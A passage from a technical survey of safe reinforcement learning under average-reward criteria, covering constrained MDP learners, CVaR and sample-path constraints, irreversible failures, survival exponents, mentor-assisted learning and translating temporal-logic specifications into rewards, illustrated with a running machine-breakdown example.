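where $z'$ is the violation after the step and $\Phi$ is a penalty function. The penalties telescope, so the total over the whole run is the ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. The agent therefore faces one fixed reward function throughout. It also has no additional probabilities to learn, because it can calculate how each action changes $z$.

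The penalty $\Phi$ is zero when the violation is negative. As the violation rises above zero, $\Phi$ grows quadratically at first and then linearly. Its slope serves as the weight on the cost, so this weight rises with the violation up to a fixed maximum. The slope of a purely quadratic penalty would have no maximum, so a single step could change the reward by an amount that grows with the length of the run.

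Regret and violation both grow like $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. The learner must be given the slack and the spans of an optimal policy. Planning takes time proportional to $T^{5/2}$, so doubling the length of a run makes planning take almost six times as long.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with three other learners and a random policy on a small chain of states where the action with the highest reward conflicts with the constraint. Each method ran ten times for 32,000 steps. With state augmentation, regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. The primal-dual method with capped values had higher regret and violation. The block-planning method of Chen and colleagues collected more reward than the benchmark, but its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps. This doesn't contradict its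 guarantee, which allows for large constants and applies to long runs.

The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors:

| Learner | Process | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-QA, Wei and colleagues | Every policy visits every state | $T^{5/6}$ | Zero or less in expectation, for very large $T$ |
| Policy optimisation, Chen and colleagues | Every policy visits every state | $\sqrt{T}$ | Constant |
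| Posterior sampling, Provodin and colleagues | Communicating | $\sqrt{T}$, averaged over problems | $\sqrt{T}$, averaged over problems |
| Block planning, Chen and colleagues | Weakly communicating | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Primal-dual with capped values, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* | Weakly communicating, with features | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| State augmentation, Yu and colleagues | Weakly communicating, with a table | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

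Over a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000. The machine's owner agreed to at most 50,000 breakdowns in that time, so a violation of 10,000 would exceed the limit by a fifth.

### Neural-network policies

In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) extended trust-region methods to average-reward problems with cost limits. They argue that a discounted cost is a poor substitute for a long-run one because it favours policies that are safe in the short term. In the machine example, the discounted estimate can be too high or too low. The true breakdown rate of "always fast" is 0.143 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted breakdowns, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to give a rate per step, come to 0.192 if the machine starts out working and 0.123 if it starts out broken. From a broken start, the policy would therefore meet a limit of 0.13 on the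 discounted rate, although its true rate is above that limit.

Like ATRPO, the algorithm makes a small policy change in each round. Among the small changes predicted to keep the cost rate within the limit, it picks the one with the largest predicted gain in reward rate. If no small change is predicted to meet the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that mainly reduces the cost.

The predictions use the old policy's stationary distribution, so the new policy may still exceed the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues proved that its cost rate is at most

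$$\ell + \nu\sqrt{2(\delta + \beta^2)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted size of the change, $\beta$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, and $\nu$ is larger when the chain mixes slowly or actions have large effects on cost. With the paper's value of $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the square root is about 0.014 if the current policy satisfies the limit, and 0.14 if it exceeds the limit by 0.1. The theorem assumes that each round's problem is solved exactly and that every policy visits every state. The practical version approximates the solution from samples, so the bound is a guide to its behaviour but does not guarantee it.

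The experiments used simulated agents on four kinds of task, with 100,000 training steps and five runs each. On a task where a four-legged robot gathers objects, ACPO earned 41.1% more reward than CPO, the standard discounted method with constraints, and 61.5% more than a variant of CPO, while staying within the cost limit. The discounted methods used a discount factor of 0.999. PPO and ATRPO have no built-in limits, so the researchers added a penalty for cost. These two methods did worst, and on the harder tasks they earned the least reward and still exceeded the limit. ACPO had more violations on the two tasks with the most complex observations.

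### Violations during learning and afterwards

The totals in the table count everything that happens while the agent learns, but they don't show whether its final policy is safe. A primal-dual learner on the machine may have an average failure rate close to 0.05 and still end training with the policy "always fast". An owner who intends to freeze the policy after training needs a guarantee for that final policy.

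*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) provides a guarantee on long-run cost for a learner with a simulator. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and solves a discounted version of the constrained problem. The final policy can exceed the limit used in planning by at most the sum of the errors from estimation, discounting and inexact optimisation. If the learner plans with a limit that is stricter than the real one by that sum, the final policy will satisfy the real limit. Violations during training don't matter here, because they happen only in the simulator.

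A learner on a real machine may have to satisfy the limit from the start, so it needs to know some safe behavior in advance. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies this problem for episodic tasks. Its algorithm starts from a known policy that satisfies the limit with a margin, and with high probability every policy it uses during learning stays within the limit. Some earlier methods with the same guarantee also require a known safe policy. Another earlier method starts without one and exceeds the limit while searching for it.

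"Always careful" is such a starting policy for the machine. An agent that knows nothing about fast running can try it on up to 5% of steps, because the failure rate couldn't exceed 0.05 even if every fast step broke the machine. Once it has enough data to establish that only about half of fast steps break the machine, it can raise the share towards 10%.

### Limits stricter than an expected average

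A policy can satisfy its limit exactly and still take large risks at some steps. The best policy for the machine averages 0.05 breakdowns per step, but each of its fast steps has a 0.5 chance of causing one. The limit restricts how often the agent runs fast, but doesn't reduce the chance of a breakdown when it does. Careful steps may also allow the agent to take more risks later. With state augmentation, 1,000 careful steps leave the violation at −50, and the agent can then run fast for about 540 steps before it incurs any penalty. In this literature, "zero violation" means only that the total doesn't exceed the allowance, as Yu and colleagues point out about Triple-QA, so individual steps can still be unsafe.

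A better choice of cost solves part of the problem. If a furnace must stay below 100 degrees, a limit on its average temperature allows it to spend half its time at 150 degrees and half at 50. An *indicator cost*, which is 1 when the temperature is above 100 and 0 otherwise, prevents this because a cool period can't offset a hot one.

A limit on long-run average cost can also restrict momentary risk. Suppose the cost is 1 on every step with more than a 10% chance of a breakdown, and the limit is 0. The share of steps on which the agent runs fast must then approach 0. This still allows any finite number of fast steps, so forbidding the action altogether is simpler. Both approaches require knowing how risky each action is in each state, which a learner doesn't know at first.

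An expected average can also hide differences between runs. Suppose the agent chooses once at random, at the start, to run the machine fast forever with probability 0.35 or carefully forever otherwise. The expected failure rate is $0.35 \times 1/7 = 0.05$, and the expected reward rate is 1.05, the same as for the best stationary policy. But 35% of machines break down almost three times as often as the limit allows.

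A *sample-path constraint* rules this out by requiring the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. In 1989, Keith Ross and Ravi Varadarajan showed that if any policy satisfies this constraint in a communicating process, a nearly optimal stationary policy does too. In a unichain process, every run of a stationary policy has the same long-run averages with probability 1, so a stationary policy that satisfies the expected limit also satisfies the sample-path one. The distinction matters for policies that depend on the past, and for processes where runs can settle into different sets of states.

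The learning guarantees also differ in whether they bound the expected violation or the violation of the actual run. Triple-QA's guarantee bounds the expected violation, so it permits the random choice between fast and careful running. The primal-dual method with capped values and the state-augmentation method bound the violation of the actual run with high probability, which rules out that choice.

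A sample-path constraint still applies only to the long run. To enforce a limit at all times, Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022 adding the remaining safety budget to the state and giving an infinite penalty for exceeding it. Yu and colleagues adopted this way of tracking cost in the state but replaced the infinite penalty with a bounded one. A fixed total budget is hard to use in a continuing task because staying within it forever requires a long-run cost rate of 0. When a single failure ends the run, the agent needs separate control over its chance of survival.

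Tail measures are useful when costs vary in size. Suppose a plant can operate in two ways. The first leaks 1 litre on 5% of steps, and the second leaks 10 litres on 0.5% of steps. Both leak 0.05 litres per step on average. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. At the 99% level, CVaR is 1 litre for the first way and 5 litres for the second, because half of the second's worst 1% of steps leak 10 litres and the other half leak nothing. The choice of level matters, because at the 90% level CVaR is 0.5 litres for both.

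Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, applied this measure to the cost of a single step in the long run. They used the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_y \left\{\, y + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - y,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

where $C$ is the cost on a step drawn from the stationary distribution. For a fixed $y$, the expression in braces is an ordinary average cost, which standard methods can minimise. The best $y$ is always one of the values that the cost can take, so it is enough to solve one standard problem for each of these values and keep the best result. It follows that a deterministic policy can achieve the lowest CVaR. Xia and Glynn also give a faster method similar to policy iteration, but it may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. More recently, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement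 Learning* (2026) takes up the problem of learning from experience under this criterion.

The formula also works for constraints. For each fixed $y$, it turns a limit on CVaR into a linear condition on the occupancy measure, so an agent can maximise its reward rate under the limit by solving one linear program for each possible cost. The best policy may again have to randomise.

CVaR adds nothing to the failure rate when every failure has the same cost. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, CVaR equals the failure rate divided by $1-\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting CVaR to a value below 1 is equivalent to limiting the failure rate. Long-run CVaR also depends only on how costs at individual steps are distributed, so, like the failure rate, it doesn't show whether failures cluster.

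## Failures that cannot be undone

A limit on the failure rate does not prevent a failure that can happen only once. If nobody can repair the machine, "always fast" breaks it after two steps on average, while "always careful" never breaks it. Both policies have a failure rate of 0, because a single breakdown in an endless run does not change the long-run average. An average can reflect such a failure only if the reward stays lower from then on.

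### Staying safe forever as a reward rate

In *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 on each step that starts in a safe state and 0 on every other step. They also make every unsafe state absorbing, so the reward rate from a state equals the probability that the system stays safe forever.

This works because the system can't return from an unsafe state. If it is safe at step $t$, it was safe at every earlier step too, so the expected reward on step $t$ is the probability that no failure has happened yet. That probability never rises, so it converges, and its limit is the probability that no failure ever happens. The average of a convergent sequence has the same limit as the sequence, so the reward rate, which is the long-run average of the expected rewards, also equals the probability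 that no failure ever happens.

With these rewards, the irreparable machine has a rate of 1 under "always careful" and 0 under "always fast". A policy that runs it fast once and carefully from then on has a rate of 0.5, the machine's chance of surviving the fast step.

In a finite process under a stationary policy, a run that stays safe forever eventually enters a group of safe states it cannot leave. The reward rate is the probability of reaching such a group. Omidi and colleagues sort states by the best achievable rate, $g^*(s)$. Some policy stays safe forever from state $s$ with probability at least $\alpha$ exactly when $g^*(s) \ge \alpha$.

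A linear program computes these rates. With any positive weights $w(s)$, it is

$$\min_{g,\,h} \sum_s w(s)\, g(s) \quad \text{subject to, for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$g(s) \ge \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s'), \qquad g(s) + h(s) \ge \mathbf{1}[s \text{ is safe}] + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s')$$

These are the two multichain optimality equations with inequalities in place of the maxima. Any $g$ that satisfies them is an upper bound on the achievable rates, and the smallest such $g$ equals the highest achievable rates. Running the irreparable machine carefully keeps it in the working state, so the second inequality for that action reduces to $g(\text{working}) \ge 1$. The smallest $g$ is then 1 for the working state and 0 for the broken state. The actions come from the dual program.

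Omidi and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems. One is the double integrator, in which a controller pushes an object back and forth along a line, and the other is balancing an inverted pendulum.

| | Double integrator | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe region | Position from 0 to 4, velocity from −3 to 3 | Angle within 0.3 radians of upright, angular velocity within 0.6 |
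| Grid of states | 161 × 161 | 201 × 201 |
| Actions | 81, from −2 to 2 | 81, from −3 to 3 |
| Random disturbance | Standard normal, clamped to between −1 and 1 | Standard normal, clamped to between −0.75 and 0.75 |

A discounted reachability method, used for comparison, finds a region where the controller can stay safe even against the worst possible disturbances. The boundary of that region moved when the discount rate changed. Without discounting, it matched the boundary of the states with a reward rate of 1. This is expected, because in a finite process a policy is safe with probability 1 only if no possible sequence of disturbances leads to a failure.

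The reward rate can also be used to rank the states outside that boundary, which a worst-case method doesn't do. Lowering the required probability towards 0.4 nearly doubled the number of acceptable states for the pendulum, but added few for the double integrator.

The linear program's running time grew much more slowly with the number of states than the discounted method's did, whatever the discount rate. However, this was partly a comparison of solution methods, because a commercial solver solved the linear program while the discounted method used value iteration.

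The safety probabilities are exact only for the grid model. Omidi and colleagues estimated each action's transition probabilities from 100 simulations and rounded every result to the nearest grid point. An outcome with probability 0.001 is missing from 90% of sets of 100 simulations, and one missing outcome can lower a state's rate from 1 to below 1. Rounding also removes some slow movement. An object moving at 0.125 travels 0.0125 per step, less than half the grid spacing of 0.0375, so it never moves in the model.

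### Reaching a target before a failure

Many tasks require reaching a target as well as avoiding unsafe states. *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018) makes both the target and the unsafe set absorbing and gives a reward of 1 per step in the target. The reward rate is then the probability of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set. A run that never enters either set scores 0 in this version, but 1 in the version of Omidi and colleagues, which makes only the unsafe states absorbing.

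Ávila and Junca prove that for any set that the process can't leave, the long-run share of time spent there equals the probability of ever entering it. If the unsafe states form such a set, this share is the probability of ever failing, and 1 minus the share is the probability of staying safe forever.

Discounting understates the probability of safely reaching a target when the target is far away. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study tasks such as a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock at low cost without hitting anyone. They use discounted values as guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of success. If the vehicle is certain to arrive after 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, whereas the undiscounted reward rate is 1. Pan and colleagues compensate by dividing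 by the average discount over successful runs, but the result is an approximation and no longer a guaranteed bound.

Ávila and Junca also solve a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its chance of reaching the target while keeping its chance of ever entering a hazard below a limit. In this problem, entering the hazard doesn't end the run. The best policy may depend on whether the agent has already entered it, so they add one bit to the state to record this and solve a larger linear program.

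In their simulations, an object steering among obstacles in a random wind avoids them until its first collision, then goes straight through them. This side effect arises because the limit applies to the probability of *any* collision, so a second one makes no difference. A designer who cares about repeated harm needs to add a penalty for each later failure.

### When every policy eventually fails

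The reward rate equals the chance of staying safe forever, so it is useful only if that chance is above 0 for some policy. If every step carries at least some fixed positive probability of failure under every policy, then failure is eventually certain and every policy has a reward rate of 0.

Policies that tie in this way can differ greatly in how long they last before failing. If one policy fails with probability one in a thousand per step and another with probability one in a million, their median lifetimes are about 693 and 693,000 steps, but both have a reward rate of 0. An airliner that exactly meets the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours also has a reward rate of 0.

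Clamping the noise keeps this problem out of Omidi and colleagues' experiments. The double integrator's controller can push with a force of 2, while the disturbance never exceeds 1, so the controller can always overcome it. Clamping changes the noise substantially, since 32% of draws from a standard normal distribution lie outside −1 to 1, and 45% lie outside the pendulum's limits. Without clamping, a long enough run of unfavorable draws would eventually push the object out of the safe region under any policy, and every true rate would be 0. With only 100 simulations per action, the model could easily leave out these rare outcomes, and the rates computed from it could still be positive.

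Under this criterion, a policy with any chance of staying safe forever also ranks above one that is certain to fail eventually, however late. Suppose a policy fails immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays safe forever. Its expected reward rate is 0.01, so it ranks above a policy that runs for a million steps on average before failing, which has a rate of 0.

### Expected lifetimes and restarts

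One way to separate policies with a reward rate of 0 is to compare their differential values, as bias optimality does for ties in general. Here the differential value is the expected number of safe steps before the failure. For a constant failure probability $p$ per step, the evaluation equation is

$$h(\text{safe}) = 1 + (1-p)\,h(\text{safe}) + p \times 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad h(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{p}$$

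The two policies above therefore have differential values of 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the safer one wins.

A mean lifetime can still be misleading, because a few very long runs can outweigh many short ones. For example, a third policy might fail with probability 0.5 on the first step and, if it survives, with probability one in three million on each later step. Its mean lifetime is about 1.5 million steps, longer than that of either constant-risk policy, although half of its runs end on the first step.

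Another option is to model a restart after each failure. The failure rate is then positive, and by the renewal-reward theorem it equals one divided by the average time between restarts. If restarts are instant, one constant-risk policy fails 1,000 times per million steps and the other fails once. The gambling policy fails about 0.67 times per million steps, so it again ranks first. With instant restarts, ranking stationary policies by failure rate is the same as ranking them by mean lifetime from the restart state.

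Modeling a failure as a restart treats the loss as recoverable, as does the reset cost for simulated robots that fall. This suits an operator who can replace a destroyed drone at a known price, but not a failure that kills someone or ends the whole system, because the reward that the agent collects after the restart would never exist. If the agent also earns reward for its task, a restart with no added penalty may give it an incentive to fail, for example when the restart returns it to a high-reward state.

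### The survival exponent

A third approach measures how fast the chance of survival shrinks. Let $H$ be the step on which the first failure happens. The *survival exponent* is

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \log \Pr(H > n)$$

The exponent is zero or negative, and values closer to zero are safer. With a constant failure probability $p$ per step, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$, so the exponent is $\log(1-p)$. This is about $-10^{-3}$ for a policy that fails once in a thousand steps and $-10^{-6}$ for one that fails once in a million.

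When the risk varies between states, the exponent comes from a matrix $M$ that contains only the policy's transition probabilities from safe states to safe states. Some rows of $M$ add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the chance of failing on the next step. The entries of $M^n$ are the probabilities of moving from one safe state to another in $n$ steps without failing, so each row adds up to the chance of surviving $n$ steps from that row's state.

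As an example, suppose that each step of waiting for a repair carries a 0.01 chance that the broken machine turns into scrap. It returns to work with probability 0.2 and stays broken with probability 0.79. Working and broken now both count as safe, and scrap is the failure. Under "always fast",

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.79 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ solve $\Lambda^2 - 1.29\,\Lambda + 0.295 = 0$ and are 0.9929 and 0.2971. Each element of $M^n$ is a combination of their $n$th powers, and the power of the smaller one soon becomes negligible. After that, every further step multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9929. The exponent is therefore the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue:

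$$\lambda = \log \Lambda = \log 0.9929 \approx -0.0071$$

The starting state affects only a constant factor, which comes from the eigenvector. The chance of surviving 100 steps is 49.5% for a machine that starts out working and 48.8% for one that starts out broken. A working machine under "always careful" never breaks, so its exponent is 0.

To choose actions, the agent solves a multiplicative version of the optimality equation:

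$$\Lambda\, e(s) = \max_a \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e(s')$$

Here $e(s)$ is positive and serves as a differential value, measuring the prospects of long survival from state $s$ compared with other states. Taking the logarithm of $\Lambda$ turns the repeated multiplication into a rate per step.

The exponent can also be written as a *risk-sensitive average*, which averages an exponential of the total reward instead of the total itself. Let $d(s)$ be the probability that the next state is safe. Dividing each row of $M$ by its $d(s)$ gives the transition probabilities of a new process that never fails. The true chance of survival is the expected product of the factors $d(X_t)$ along a run of this new process, so

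$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \log d(X_t)\right)\right]$$

An ordinary average takes the expected value of $\log d(X_t)$ directly. For the machine that can turn into scrap, this gives −0.00716, while the exponent is −0.00714. The exponent is always at least as close to zero as the ordinary average, because the exponential gives more weight to runs that pass through few dangerous states.

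The difference is tiny here, but it can be large when runs settle into separate regions. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of ending up in a region where failures happen once in ten million steps and a 99% chance of ending up in one where they happen once in a hundred. Its exponent is about $-10^{-7}$, determined entirely by the safer region. By this measure it ranks above the policy that fails once in a million steps, even though 99% of its runs last only about 100 steps on average.

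Early risk is invisible to the exponent as well:

| Policy | Chance of staying safe forever | Mean safe steps | Failures per million steps, with instant restarts | Survival exponent | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in a thousand steps | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $-10^{-3}$ | 36.8% |
| Fails once in a million steps | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | $-10^{-6}$ | 99.9% |
| Gambles at the start | 0 | 1,500,000 | 0.67 | $-0.33 \times 10^{-6}$ | 50.0% |

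The gambling policy ranks first by mean lifetime, failure rate and exponent, but it has the highest chance of still being safe only after about 1.04 million steps. For any shorter deployment, the policy that fails once in a million steps is the better choice.

### Learning a policy with a good exponent

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) combines the survival exponent with an ordinary average cost. On each step, an *emergency controller* chooses an action to maximise the exponent, and a *regular controller* chooses one to keep the average cost of the task low. The emergency controller is designed for the case where the regular one chooses the most dangerous action available, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller behaving sensibly.

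The emergency controller keeps a value $Q(s,u,v)$ for each state $s$, regular action $u$ and emergency action $v$. After each step it applies

$$Q(s,u,v) \leftarrow Q(s,u,v) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}[S' \text{ is safe}]\,\frac{\max_{v'}\min_{u'} Q(S',u',v')}{Q_{\text{ref}}} - Q(s,u,v)\right)$$

$S'$ is the next state, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of one fixed reference entry. This update is a multiplicative counterpart of RVI Q-learning that divides by the reference value instead of subtracting it. The reference value converges to the best eigenvalue, just as it converges to the reward rate in RVI Q-learning. Suppose the old value is 0.9, the step size is 0.1 and the reference value is 0.98. If the next state is safe and has a value of 0.95, the estimate rises to 0.907. If the next state is unsafe, it falls to 0.81. The agent doesn't need to know the probability of failure because it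 learns from the failures it observes.

The regular controller uses standard average-cost Q-learning on an altered process, with transition probabilities

$$\hat p(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\, e(s')}{\Lambda\, e(s)}$$

For fixed policies, the altered process describes how the system behaves given that it survives for a very long time. For the machine that can turn into scrap, the chance of a repair on each step when it is broken rises from 0.2 to 0.204, because machines that survive tend to have been repaired quickly. The algorithm learns $\Lambda$ and $e$ separately for each pair of actions. Because failures never happen in the altered process, the regular controller receives no direct penalty for a dangerous action, and safety depends on the emergency controller.

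Both controllers learn at the same time, but the regular controller's step size shrinks faster, so it changes slowly enough to treat the emergency controller as almost settled. Researchers call this a two-timescale algorithm. The emergency controller also changes its preferred action in a state only when the alternative is better by a fixed margin, which stops it from switching back and forth between nearly equal actions.

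Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency values converge with probability 1. They also prove a safety guarantee that applies when every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the next state safe, whatever the regular controller does. In that case, the best exponent is 0, and if the agent no longer explores, the policy that the emergency values converge to stays safe forever with probability 1.

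The guarantee doesn't cover training, or a policy taken from a finite training run. The convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions in every safe state on a fixed share of steps. If any combination can cause a failure, the agent will cause infinitely many failures while it learns. After each failure, the algorithm starts a new episode from a safe state. This works in a simulator, but a physical system can't be reset after an irreversible failure.

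Lin and colleagues compared the algorithm with RCRL and RESPO, two earlier methods for avoiding unsafe states that use discounted objectives. The first task is a grid of 25 cells, with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. In the second, CarGoal, a simulated car must get past a barrier of eight hazards. The researchers reduced this task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They trained each method 100 times per task, for 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 on CarGoal, and evaluated the policies over at most 60 decisions.

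In both tasks, the emergency controller chooses between "Normal" and "Shield". Shield blocks moves into hazards, but on the grid it also lowers the probability of the intended move from 0.7 to 0.6. The new algorithm's final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and reached the goal more often than the other two methods, both of which had high violation probabilities.

These results are weaker evidence for the exponent than they appear. The designers built a perfectly safe action, Shield, into each task. All three methods could use it, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But with Shield available, the best exponent is 0 in both tasks, and a method that maximises the chance of staying safe forever could also find a safe policy. Neither task tests the case where an exponent is needed, in which every policy eventually fails. CarGoal also violates an assumption of the convergence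 proof, because some of its safe states can't be reached from others.

Training was less safe than the final policies. The agent explored with probability 0.1 and then picked one of the two emergency actions at random, so it used Normal on at least 5% of training steps. On the grid, a Normal move aimed at a neighbouring hazard enters it with probability at least 0.7. Lin and colleagues evaluated saved policies with exploration switched off and did not count violations during training.

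### Learning when mistakes are permanent

An agent that starts with no knowledge can't avoid this problem by exploring more cleverly. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart in advance, and it can't go back after trying one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, such as recoverable errors, prior knowledge of a safe policy or outside help.

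Some guarantees avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has failed so badly that its actions no longer make any difference therefore counts as optimal. A stricter benchmark compares the agent with a policy that starts from the original state and follows its own path.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round the agent sees an input $x$ and takes an action $a$, whose payoff $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It aims to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking in a vanishing share of rounds.

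To learn anything about a new input, the agent must be able to transfer advice from similar ones. The paper assumes that the mentor's action for an input $x'$ is nearly as safe for a nearby input $x$ as the mentor's own action there:

$$\left|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant.

Even this isn't enough in general. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice in one section doesn't help in the others. For example, suppose there are a million rounds with random inputs between 0 and 1, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe averages one in 40,000 and never exceeds one in 20,000. But the agent gets no advice in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Over roughly 450,000 wrong guesses,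 its chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about one in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an ordinary prediction algorithm to learn. The agent then predicts the mentor's action and checks whether the mentor gave that same action when asked earlier about a similar input. If so, the agent acts on the prediction, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The prediction algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be, so the total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to 0 as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

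The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. The 2025 paper shows that it can, under similar assumptions. Even when the mentor starts from the same state and follows its own path, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's. Earlier results of this kind required a finite number of states, all of which an agent can eventually ask about.

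The number of questions may still be impractical. In the 2025 bound for avoiding catastrophe, it grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the upper bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when $n$ is 1 and 534,000 when $n$ is 10, though an agent might need fewer. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose risk might jump at a size of 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would then need different treatment, even though they look similar by size alone.

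The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a constant one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it will eventually cause one, and so will an agent that performs just as well. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding a high-stakes application if no such mentor exists.

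## Translating logical specifications into average reward

With suitable rewards, a policy's reward rate can equal its probability of staying safe forever, or of reaching a target before a failure. Both requirements apply to a whole run, as do many others, such as "keep returning to the charger" or "visit the depot once and never again". Researchers in formal verification write such requirements as logical formulas and score a policy by the probability that a run satisfies the formula. To use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, they have to translate the formula into rewards.

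### Requirements as formulas

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a run using labels, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the machine is working". The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at this step and every later one", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at this step or some later one". Other operators express "at the next step" and "until".

Take the version of the machine that can turn into scrap. On each step of waiting for a repair, it returns to work with probability 0.2 and turns into scrap with probability 0.01. If it starts out broken, the two policies satisfy three typical requirements with these probabilities:

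| Requirement | Formula | Always careful | Always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid: the machine never turns into scrap | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{scrap}$ | 0.952 | 0 |
| Eventually reach: the machine works at some point | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{working}$ | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Infinitely often: the machine always works again later | $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{working}$ | 0.952 | 0 |

With probability 0.2/0.21, or about 0.952, the machine is repaired before it is scrapped. A careful agent then keeps it working forever, while a fast agent keeps breaking it until it is scrapped.

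If a run violates "always avoid" or satisfies "eventually reach", it does so at a specific step. The labels up to any given step cannot determine whether a run satisfies "infinitely often", because the rest of the run could still satisfy or violate it.

*Omega-regular* specifications include every LTL formula and also some patterns that LTL can't express, such as "the machine works on every second step, whatever it does in between". Every omega-regular specification has a finite automaton that recognises it.

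### Automata and product processes

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. An automaton for this requirement has three states: no visits so far, one visit, and more than one. It reads the labels of each step and moves to its next state by a fixed rule.

An infinite run has no last step, so the automaton accepts or rejects it according to the states it visits infinitely often. A *Rabin automaton* has a list of pairs of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for some pair, it visits at least one state of the first set infinitely often and every state of the second set only finitely often. The car's automaton needs only one pair, with "one visit" in the first set and nothing in the second. The count never goes down, so the automaton accepts exactly the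 runs in which it reaches "one visit" and stays there.

The *product process* combines the decision process with the automaton. Each of its states pairs a state of the process with a state of the automaton, such as "on the road, one visit so far". The automaton adds no randomness, so the transition probabilities are those of the original process, and a policy satisfies the specification with the same probability in both. The product also removes the need for separate memory. The car has to act differently on the road before and after its visit. A stationary policy on the product can do this because the state records the visit, whereas a stationary policy based on location alone cannot.

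### What discounted rewards cannot express

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an *optimality-preserving translation*, which takes the states, actions, labels and specification and produces a reward objective. Every policy that is optimal for this objective must also maximise the probability of satisfying the specification. The translation can't use the transition probabilities, because a learner doesn't know them, so the same rewards must work for all possible probabilities.

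Alur and colleagues proved that no translation to discounted reward works for "eventually reach" or "always avoid" specifications if the process stays unchanged. This holds even when the rewards come from a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that issues rewards depending on what has happened so far.

In the counterexample, the agent has one real decision, between a direct route and a slow one. The direct route leads to the target on the next step with probability, say, 0.9, and otherwise to a dead end. The slow route leads to a waiting area, from which the agent reaches the target with a small probability on each step, for example 0.001. The slow route eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is the right choice for "eventually reach".

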